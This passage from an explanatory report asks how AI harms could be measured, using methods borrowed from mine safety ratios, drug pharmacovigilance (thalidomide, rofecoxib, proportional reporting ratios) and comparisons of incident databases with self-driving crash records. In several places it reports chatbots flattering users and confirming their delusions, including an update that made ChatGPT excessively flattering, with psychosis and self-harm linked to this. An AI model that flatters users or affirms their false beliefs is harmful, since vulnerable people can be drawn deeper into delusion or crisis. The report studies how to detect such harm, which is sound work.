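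The raw totals do not form a triangle either. For each death, the mines reported about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 129 injuries with lost or restricted days, 62 lesser injuries and 29 near misses. Reported near misses are few because the law requires mines to report only certain kinds, such as unplanned roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Mines probably also leave out some minor injuries. Severity ratios from compulsory reports therefore depend heavily on what the law requires.

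Evidence from outside mining is mixed. Yorio and Moore's literature review cites a British study of medication errors that found no fixed ratio, and several studies in other settings that found one. Across American workplaces, EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reported that recorded injuries fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours between 1993 and 2016, yet deaths reached an eight-year high of 5,190 in 2016. This is weaker evidence against Heinrich than it may seem, because the injury figure is a rate, while the death figure is a count that would grow with the workforce. Still, the report said that deaths and life-altering injuries had not fallen nearly as much as injuries overall.

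### Do they have the same causes?

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten most common causes of each type of incident in the same mining records. The table shows five of these causes, with a dash where a cause was not in the top ten for that type of incident.

| Cause | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
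| Powered haulage (vehicles and conveyors, for example) | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | – |
| Slips and falls | 10% | 3% | 25% | – |
| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling materials | – | 46% | 34% | – |

Handling materials was the leading cause of injuries with lost days but was not among the ten leading causes of death. A mine could therefore prevent a third of these injuries and hardly reduce its deaths. Similarly, a run of deaths involving trucks would be of little use for estimating how many miners were hurting their hands and backs.

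Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992), in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, investigated 99 serious accidents in Finland on site. The 20 fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in the factors behind them. The study was small and did not test minor injuries. But if causes differ even between fatal and other serious accidents, it would be surprising if deaths and minor injuries had the same causes. However, Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found consistent causes for events of low and high severity.

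One of the two main replies from Heinrich's defenders relies on a power law, in which the number of accidents falls by a constant factor each time their severity is multiplied by a given amount. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) found that American accident statistics follow this pattern and interpreted it as a sign that accidents of every size have a common origin, as they do in a sandpile where one more grain can set off a slide of any size. A power law would imply regular ratios, but it is weak evidence of a common origin because many different processes can produce a power law.

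Moore and colleagues offer a better defence, arguing that minor incidents can predict deaths without sharing their causes. A badly run mine may have both careless lifting and badly maintained trucks, so a manager with several mines can use minor incidents to decide which one needs attention. Moore and colleagues also expect that reducing minor incidents would reduce deaths, perhaps because the effort improves the whole safety culture. Their data don't show this, because they did not study what happened when a mine tried to reduce minor incidents. A mine could reduce hand injuries by providing better gloves, for example, but this would not make its trucks safer.

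### What a ratio for AI would need

A severity ratio for AI would need a consistent scale of severity, which existing records don't provide. Abraham and colleagues found that 96% of 75 incidents involving self-driving cars were in the two mildest categories and none was in the category "severe", even though people had died in well-known crashes in 2016 and 2018. With no incidents coded as severe, the number of milder incidents per severe one can't be calculated. Abraham and colleagues recommend using established injury scales, which would work for crashes but not for delusions or lost judgement.

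Each kind of harm would also need its own ratio. Using one ratio for crashes, delusions and suicides would repeat the mistake of applying 7,000 illnesses per death to every germ. Even a ratio for delusions alone might combine people whose illness began during heavy chatbot use with people who were already ill, and the number of milder cases per severe case could be very different in these two groups.

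Researchers would then have to count severe and milder harm in the same population, without relying on reports. At the rates in the invented example near the start, a survey of 5,000 users would find about 100 people with milder harm, but finding 100 severe cases would take 5 million users. Researchers would therefore have to combine the survey with something much larger, such as a search of health records, and allow for the background rate in both. So far, researchers have taken ratios from Claude conversations, but these compare conversations, not people's later health.

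The result might soon be out of date, because a company can change its chatbot for every user overnight. If crisis care improved, for example, the old ratio would be too low.

Growth in use would also matter, as it does in back-calculation. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between January 2025 and February 2026. If severe harm took a year to develop, the severe cases seen in February 2026 would reflect a user base about a third the size of that month's.

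A more basic limitation is that researchers would have to count milder harm directly to measure the ratio, and that count would already provide the estimate the ratio was meant to give. The ratio could then help update the estimate between surveys, provided that the chatbot and the way people used it had not changed much since the last one.

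## Drug safety: finding harm in case reports

A severity ratio is useful only once somebody knows that a product does harm. The first evidence that a medicine does harm is often a few *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients or companies choose to send in. Doctors traced thousands of birth defects to the sedative thalidomide after noticing very unusual defects in a small number of babies. By contrast, the painkiller rofecoxib was on sale for five years, and spontaneous reports did little to reveal that it was causing heart attacks.

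### Thalidomide: nerve damage, then birth defects

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, writes that it was sold in 46 countries and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Many of these children had arms with short or missing long bones.

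The first harm doctors linked to the drug was much milder. On 31 December 1960, the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had tingling feet and hands after taking thalidomide for eight months to two years. The symptoms eased when the patients stopped taking it, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

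Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, read the letter early in 1961. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled thinking that a simple sleeping pill should not damage nerves. She wondered what the drug might do to a fetus if a few months of it could damage an adult's nerves. Merrell, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States, had studied its use only in late pregnancy. Merrell's representative argued that the drug was so widely used that somebody would have noticed any problem. Doctors in Europe had already noticed more babies with malformed limbs, but had not yet connected the malformations with thalidomide.

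Nerve damage helped doctors link thalidomide to birth defects in 1961. Vandenbroucke (2003), in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect*, writes that the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz began to suspect the drug because the mother of one malformed baby had developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. According to Lost Women of Science (2024), a father suspected the tablets because he had read that they could cause nerve damage. In both accounts, the milder harm led someone to suspect the drug of causing the severe one.

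Doctors therefore noticed the nerve damage first, although the limb defects had probably begun earlier. The *Socio-historical analysis* dates the first documented limb defect after exposure to thalidomide to 1956, four years before Florence's letter, and babies were being harmed throughout the period when doctors knew only about the tingling.

No one could have used a severity ratio to estimate the number of birth defects from the number of nerve damage cases, or the reverse. Nerve damage came after months of use, whereas thalidomide harmed an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, at doses that Kelsey said had no effect on the mother. A country where people took the drug every night for insomnia would have had many cases of nerve damage for each malformed baby, and a country where doctors mostly prescribed it for morning sickness would have had few. The birth defects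 are an extreme example of harm to a susceptible subgroup, in this case embryos at a particular stage of development.

### Why a few cases were enough

Limb defects of this kind were almost unheard of before thalidomide. If the background rate were one in 100,000 births, a hospital that delivered 3,000 babies a year would see one case every 33 years on average. The chance of seeing two or more in a single year would be about one in 2,300, so a doctor who saw two would have good reason to ask what the mothers had taken. The cases could still be a coincidence, because among 2,300 such hospitals, about one a year would see two or more by chance.

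Now suppose the same hospital treats 500 heart attacks a year. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by 20 or more, so nobody would notice 20 additional heart attacks, let alone two.

The Australian obstetrician William McBride had prescribed thalidomide freely and knew roughly how many of his patients had taken it, so he could report a rate as well as a list of cases. In December 1961 he reported that one in five of these patients had given birth to a severely malformed child. Lenz went further and compared the rate of defects among the children of women who took the drug with the rate normally expected. In Hamburg, the new defects had reached 0.17% of births, while other kinds of birth defect had not become more common.

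Investigators could still miss the cause if they were wrong about who had been exposed to the drug. Kelsey recalled that another investigator, H. Weicker, suspected thalidomide and asked American hospitals whether they were seeing the same deformities. Only one centre, in Cincinnati, had any cases. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, and so concluded that it couldn't be responsible. Merrell was based in Cincinnati and had given the drug to doctors for trials, so the results were a good fit with thalidomide being the cause.

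### Rofecoxib: more of a common illness

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Regulators approved it in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Many users were old enough to be at risk of a heart attack even without the drug.

The first strong evidence linking rofecoxib to heart attacks came from a trial in 2000, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Even with this fivefold difference, a doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would probably have seen no heart attacks over the length of the trial, and a single one would not have seemed strange.

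Because the trial compared two active drugs, its result could have meant either that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. People at first chose the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent four-fifths of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. A Merck trial called *APPROVe* settled the question because it compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Merck was running that trial to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, and *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* calls it an unexpected source for the decision to withdraw the drug.

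*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports an excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in that trial. It multiplies this by 80 million users to suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million additional events worldwide. This estimate is probably much too high, because the extra risk in the trial appeared after 18 months of treatment, and many of the 80 million must have taken the drug for far less time.

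Patadia and colleagues looked back at health records covering 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, the records already showed 4.5 times as many heart attacks as expected during rofecoxib use, although the ratio later settled at about two. In the World Health Organization's collection of spontaneous reports, the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks crossed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal.

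This comparison somewhat understates how useful the reports were. Patadia and colleagues counted only a few narrow terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and found no report for rofecoxib before late 2003. But according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the rofecoxib reports sent to the FDA from 1999 onwards. The comparison also favors the health records, because the researchers already knew which drug and illness to examine, and their method did not adjust for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and those who did not.

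Moslemzadeh and colleagues used two more careful designs on British health records. In a *case-control* study, they matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, and found that current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use. In a *case-crossover* study, they compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This design, which removes stable differences between people, such as unchanging smoking habits, found an 83% higher risk.

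| Evidence | When it first pointed to a risk |
|---|---|
| Trial against naproxen | 2000, but explained away |
| European health records | Third quarter of 2000, in hindsight |
| British records, case-crossover study | Two years after launch, in hindsight |
| British records, case-control study | Three years after launch, in hindsight |
| Trial against a placebo | September 2004 |
| World Health Organization reports | Fourth quarter of 2004 |

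The case-crossover result may be too high, because rofecoxib use was rising quickly at the time. When use of a drug is rising, people are more likely to be taking it just before an illness than a year earlier, even if the drug is harmless. The same problem would affect a study of chatbot users whose breakdowns happened while chatbot use was growing quickly.

Another approach needs no record of who took the drug. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5% when rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, were both on sale. The excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. The timing is striking, but the drugs may not explain all of the rise. If one in ten people at risk took them, users would have had to suffer heart attacks at nearly three times the normal rate to account for the whole increase.

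Whether doctors notice that a drug causes an illness depends at least as much on how common the illness already is as on how severe it is. A drug that gives 20 people in a million a liver disease that almost nobody else gets will probably attract attention. A drug that raises the risk of heart attack from 1% to 1.2% will harm 100 times as many people, but their doctors may never suspect it, even though a heart attack is as severe as many of the rare reactions that doctors do notice. If chatbots made depression slightly more common, that would be closer to the heart attack case.

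### How regulators find a signal

After thalidomide, several countries set up systems to collect reports of suspected side effects, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The databases soon became too large to read in full, so statisticians devised methods, known as *disproportionality analysis*, to find drugs and harms that are reported together unusually often.

A similar database for chatbots might hold 600 reports about chatbot A and 3,000 about other chatbots. An analyst would first sort them into a two-by-two table.

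| | Reports of delusions | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 570 | 600 |
| Other chatbots | *c* = 60 | *d* = 2,940 | 3,000 |

Delusions make up 5% of the reports about chatbot A and 2% of those about the others. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one percentage by the other:

**PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 5% ÷ 2% = 2.5**

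The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) does almost the same thing, but compares delusion reports with all other reports instead of with the total:

**ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = 2.58**

The *information component* (IC) starts from the number of reports one would expect if delusions were equally common in reports about every chatbot. Of all 3,600 reports, 90 concern delusions, which is 2.5%, so one would expect 15 among the 600 about chatbot A. The IC measures how many times the expected number has to double to reach the observed one. With *N* as the total number of reports,

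**IC = log₂ [*a* × *N* / ((*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*))] = log₂ (30 / 15) = 1**

Analysts then check that the result is large enough, and based on enough reports, to deserve attention. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) used three minimum criteria that are still common: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level. The thresholds for the other two measures come from *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024).

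| Measure | Result for chatbot A | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 2.5, with 30 reports and a chi-squared of 17 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared of at least 4 |
| ROR | 2.58 (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 4.03) | Lower end of the interval above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.0 (lower limit about 0.6) | Lower limit above 0 |

Chatbot A passes all three tests, so someone should read the 30 reports. Cutroneo and colleagues insist on this step. They call the statistical result alone a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a true signal. A reviewer would check for duplicates, which can inflate the numbers considerably, and look for other explanations in each patient's history.

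Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs in the Yellow Card database and found 481 drug-reaction combinations that met them. Of these, 70% were known side effects, which is evidence that the method can detect real effects. Another 13% were probably due to the illness being treated, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation.

A diabetes drug may attract reports of pancreatitis because diabetes itself makes pancreatitis more likely. Similarly, a chatbot that lonely or frightened people use for company may attract more reports of breakdowns than one that programmers use at work, even if both chatbots are harmless.

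### Why the ratio is not a rate

None of these formulas includes the number of users, so chatbot A's PRR is 2.5 however many people use each chatbot. If A has 10 million users and the others have 200 million between them, A has three delusion reports per million users and the others have 0.3, so A's rate is ten times as high. But if A has 100 million users and the others have 10 million, A's rate is 0.3 per million and theirs is six, so A's rate is one-twentieth of theirs.

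Knowing the number of users would not be enough to calculate an incidence rate either, because most harms are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. If that applied to chatbot A, its 30 reports would represent 500 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would mean between about 170 and 1,500 cases.

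In some settings, doctors are also more likely to report serious reactions than other reactions. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported as a typical one. In hospitals, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. No single correction for under-reporting would therefore work even for medicines, and there is little reason to apply one to chatbots. A person with a delusion may not think anything is wrong, and usually no prescribing doctor knows what the person has been using.

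The method is popular partly because anyone can download the FDA's reports and calculate the ratios. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies use the ratios to claim that a drug caused a harm, or that it is riskier than another drug. When researchers have compared these ratios with risks measured in proper studies, the correlation has been moderate to weak. A high ratio can be a good reason to run such a study, but it doesn't show how many people the drug has harmed.

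### Publicity and masking

Press coverage can be enough to create a signal. Suppose half of the 30 delusion reports about chatbot A came from people who had read about a similar case in the newspapers. Without those 15 reports, which make up 0.4% of the database, delusions would account for 15 of the 585 reports about chatbot A, or 2.6%. The PRR would fall from 2.5 to about 1.3 and chi-squared would be only 0.5, so there would no longer be a signal.

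Reports prompted by publicity can be accurate. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in Patadia and colleagues' collection, 93% had happened before rofecoxib's withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards. Most may have been real heart attacks in people who took the drug. However, the jump in reports after the withdrawal could not have been caused by a jump in harm, because by then almost nobody was taking the drug. Reports to the FDA from lawyers also grew substantially after the trial in 2000, while the number from doctors stayed level.

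An analyst can calculate the ratio month by month and see whether it rose before or after the first news story. For this comparison, the date of the report matters more than the date of the harm, as in the rofecoxib case. If the ratio was 1.3 in the 15 reports made before any publicity and 2.5 later, the 1.3 is the better guide. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent research has found that publicity is less of a problem for signal detection than people used to think.

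Publicity about chatbots in general would affect the PRR much less than publicity about one of them. If it doubled the delusion reports for every chatbot, A would have 60 delusion reports out of 630 and the others 120 out of 3,060, and the PRR would still be 2.4. But coverage is seldom so even. Early reports of chatbot delusions were mostly about ChatGPT, which also had the most users.

The opposite problem is *masking*, in which a large number of reports about one product hides a signal about another. Suppose that chatbot B accounts for 1,000 of the 3,000 reports about other chatbots, and that 100 of B's reports concern delusions instead of 20. The share of delusion reports among the other chatbots rises from 2% to 4.7%, so chatbot A's PRR falls to 1.1 even though the reports about A haven't changed. Leaving B out of the comparison restores A's ratio to 2.5, and Cutroneo and colleagues recommend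 repeating the analysis this way when they suspect masking.

Many unrelated complaints can have the same effect. If 600 people complained about a privacy leak at chatbot A, delusions would make up only 2.5% of its reports, and the signal would disappear. A low ratio is therefore not evidence that a product is safe.

### Deciding whether the product was the cause

After receiving the individual reports, a reviewer judges whether the drug caused the harm in each patient. Two of the most useful clues are whether the patient recovers after stopping the drug (*dechallenge*) and whether the problem returns when the patient takes it again (*rechallenge*). Florence used dechallenge when he saw his patients' tingling ease after they stopped taking thalidomide.

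In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues published a well-known checklist, still cited in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), that turns these clues into a score. It adds one point if the patient recovered after stopping the drug and two if the problem returned when they took it again. The score also depends on, for example, whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, whether a higher dose made it worse, and whether something else could have caused it. A total of 1 to 4 makes the drug a "possible" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, and 9 or more a "definite" one.

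If a man became deluded after two months of heavy chatbot use and recovered in hospital without his phone, his case would get two points because the illness followed the use and one because he recovered after stopping. If he had also been sleeping badly, and his doctors thought this alone could explain the illness, the case would lose a point, and the chatbot would be a "possible" cause with a score of 2. If they ruled out every other cause, the case would gain two points instead, and the chatbot would be a "probable" cause with a score of 5. The result depends mostly on how confident the doctors are about the role of his sleep.

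His recovery is also weaker evidence than it would be for a drug, because going into hospital removes the chatbot but adds medication, regular sleep and other people to talk to. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient with another competing cause, since a drug had set off the psychosis and the chatbot had agreed with the delusions. Stopping both at once could not show how much each had contributed.

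Deliberately re-exposing a recovered patient would be unethical, but people go back to chatbots on their own. If a patient relapsed each time he resumed long conversations, and not when he used a chatbot only for work, that would be stronger evidence than a single recovery. However, the relapse might have begun first and led him to resume the long conversations.

Stopping a drug to see whether the harm goes away, or restarting it to see whether the harm returns, is little use when the harm is permanent. Stopping thalidomide does not repair a malformed limb, and nobody can test whether a suicide would have happened without the chatbot. In such cases, investigators have to look at the timing, check for other possible causes and compare exposed and unexposed groups.

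Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. If so, the harm may require both, as when two medicines are dangerous only in combination.

### Applying the methods to chatbots

In April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked Congress to require continuing safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for chatbots, according to MedCity News (2026). The AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* argued that existing regulation was not designed for systems that adapt and generate their own content. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* also uses the language of drug safety, where an "adverse event" is any harm that follows use, whether or not the product caused it. It argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies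 more causality than the evidence supports.

The basic procedure would carry over well to AI. A regulator could collect reports in a standard form, remove duplicates, look for harms reported more often than expected and have clinicians read the cases behind them. This would improve on the current evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

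One difficulty is that AI companies keep changing their chatbots, whereas a company applying to sell a drug has to show the FDA that it will make the drug the same way every time. Suppose 200 of the 600 reports about chatbot A date from a month when an update made it unusually flattering, and 22 of those concern delusions, compared with eight of the other 400. The PRR against other chatbots is then 5.5 for that month and 1.0 for the rest of the period. The overall PRR of 2.5 describes neither version, and an analyst could calculate the two separately only if each report recorded the date of use or the model version.

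Chatbot use is also more continuous than a course of tablets. The case-crossover method works best when people are exposed for a while and then stop, and when the harm follows quickly. It works poorly for someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year, because they have no unexposed months to compare, and worse if a delusion developed gradually.

Chatbot use has no fixed dose either. Drug researchers can look for a *dose-response relationship*, in which more of the drug goes with more harm. With rofecoxib, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clearly higher risk only after more than three months of continuous use, and almost the same risk at high and low daily doses. A researcher could count hours or messages with a chatbot, but a useful measure of dose would also need to include what the chatbot said, because an hour of help with a spreadsheet is not equivalent to an hour of being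 told that one has discovered a new law of physics.

AI companies could have better data on exposure than drug researchers, because a chatbot company can record every message. Moslemzadeh and colleagues had to fill in missing doses and assume that a prescription of unknown length lasted 28 days, and they could not know whether patients had taken the tablets.

A harder problem is finding something to compare a chatbot with. A drug database covers many unrelated medicines, so a harm caused by one class of drugs stands out against the rest. A chatbot database would cover only a few similar products. If they all doubled their users' risk of delusions, each would have a proportional reporting ratio of about 1, and the analysis would miss the population-wide shift. It could still reveal that one chatbot was worse than the others.

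To find a common harm from AI, researchers would need the kind of evidence that worked for rofecoxib, either trials or records that include both exposure and illness. Medical records routinely include prescriptions, which is why researchers could go back and find the heart attacks. Doctors seldom record chatbot use, because the patient has to mention it and the doctor has to think it worth writing down.

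## Self-driving cars: news reports compared with compulsory crash reports

Drug researchers could check spontaneous reports of heart attacks against health records. AI researchers can seldom make a similar check, but they can for self-driving cars. California requires every company testing these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year. Researchers can therefore compare a database built from news reports with a nearly complete count of these collisions.

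### How the two main databases collect incidents

Volunteers supply most of the reports in the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article when they happen to read about an incident, and editors decide whether it describes a new event or adds to an existing entry.

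*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to involve a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, and that probably would not have happened in the same way without AI. It excludes ordinary inconvenience and wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on. A chatbot that made a million people slightly overconfident would therefore produce no entry, even if the editors followed the guide perfectly.

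The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep 10 to 30, either as incidents, which caused harm, or as hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, about ten times as many entries in total as in the AI Incident Database.

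Some of these entries are duplicates, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and can record a lawsuit filed a year later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of self-harm linked to chatbots and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Another entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises*, covers at least 12 hospital admissions and a death.

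### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 90% of the harms that reach each step pass it, 53% end up in the database. If 50% pass each step, fewer than 2% do.

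A fatal robotaxi crash passes nearly every step towards being recorded, because there is a body, a police file and a regulator's investigation. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The company may replace that model before anyone notices the pattern. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent rich countries, well-known companies and spectacular events.

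Some harms are also hard to list as separate events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as thousands, and it had no clear beginning or end. The paper adds that a harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

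These biases can distort trends because they change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention grows with the use of AI and leads to more reports, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a given year.

Counting the articles attached to each incident does not solve the problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single enthusiastic contributor often adds many of an incident's articles, and one contributor described stopping when the articles became repetitive or time ran out. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares each theme's share of coverage, but that share can fall while the harm grows if coverage of other themes grows faster.

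### Checking the database against California's records

Abraham and colleagues studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which were linked to 565 news reports. They compared the monthly count with California's collision records over 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

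The correlation between the monthly series of news reports and compulsory crash reports was 0.123, so only 1.5% of the variation in one was associated with the other. Because news can be slow to appear, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a delay of two months, which is below the threshold of about 0.21 for statistical significance with 85 months of data.

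Small numbers explain part of the weak correlation. If the database had recorded a random one in twelve of California's collisions, a month with ten collisions would often have produced no entry, so the entries would not have followed the collisions closely. If monthly collisions had a standard deviation of 5.5, which is plausible for counts of up to 22, such a sample would have given a correlation between 0.4 and 0.5, still much higher than the actual figure.

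The two series also count different things. The 75 incidents include crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising, crashes in other states, and a 2017 incident involving wildfires and the navigation app Waze. None of these belongs in California's records of autonomous vehicle collisions. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair, but someone who plotted the database's "autonomous vehicle" incidents to see whether robotaxis were becoming more dangerous would also be counting these incidents.

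Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months of each series into six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", using the level and recent trend of the counts. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

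**κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the method put these months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California never had such a month, so the two series could not agree in those 46 months. They agreed in only a third of the other 39.

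Abraham and colleagues also used an algorithm to find turning points, months when the average level of a series changes. The algorithm adds a turning point only when this improves the fit by more than a set penalty. It found five in California's records and three in the database, and two of them matched, in February 2021 and November 2024. If the database's three had fallen at random, the chance of two or more exact matches would have been less than 1%, so the database was not pure noise. However, the November 2024 match may be partly due to the method, which scales up the most recent months to allow for late reports. The database missed changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

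Finally, Abraham and colleagues divided the incidents by miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024 there were 39 incidents, and cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, which would add up to a large improvement over four years. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this steep would appear 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. They take this to suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but the evidence is weak, especially since the incidents came from several states and the miles only from California.

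### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues concluded that people who know an industry can still learn from the database, even though its counts alone are a poor guide. To demonstrate this, they left out Tesla and concentrated on California. They assumed that no company would make its cars less safe, so the number of incidents would depend on how far the cars drove. They picked out three important events from the news reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a June 2022 crash that caused several injuries and marked Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023.

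The researchers say this recovered two of the most important turning points in California's records. The match is fairly loose, since the nearest turning points were in December 2021, six months before the first Cruise crash, and August 2023, two months before the second. The researchers had also compared the database with California's records, so they were not blind to the collision data. A better test would give the news reports to several panels that had never seen that data and check how closely the panels agreed with the records and with one another.

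The assumption that the cars' safety stays constant is a bigger problem. If incidents depend only on miles driven, every increase in incidents means more driving, and a panel could never detect that the cars had become more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment rather than in risk. The assumption would be even less suitable for chatbots, because an update can change their behavior. OpenAI's update of April 2025, for example, made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

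The news reports include details that a table of collisions leaves out, such as where each company was operating and why it stopped. An expert could use these details to decide what to investigate, but would still need counts of miles driven and collisions to find out whether risk had changed.

### Deepfakes, with no true rate to check against

Early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that the *Guardian* reported this four days later as the finding of a study. No regulator counts deepfakes, so journalists had no official figure to check.

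Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They measured exposure by the number of people who had starred, or bookmarked, eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". After these adjustments, incidents were unusually rare for five years, jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

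They consider this finding defensible because it held when they changed the half-life of the stars and several other settings, but such stability is weak evidence that a result is true. Their main conclusions about self-driving cars also held when they changed the settings, yet the phases hardly agreed with California's records.

A change in reporting could also explain the jump. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often entered the database years later, whereas the median delay after 2021 was one day. If contributors had started to look for deepfakes more actively, entries would have risen even if the harm had not. Stars are also a doubtful measure of exposure because they count bookmarks rather than use, so they can include people who never used a tool and miss criminals who did. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came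 out in 2023, more than a year after the jump.

Deepfakes very probably became more common after 2022, as the tools improved and became easier to use. The database doesn't show how much more common they became, or whether the harm per deepfake changed.

### Did the severe crashes point to more minor ones?

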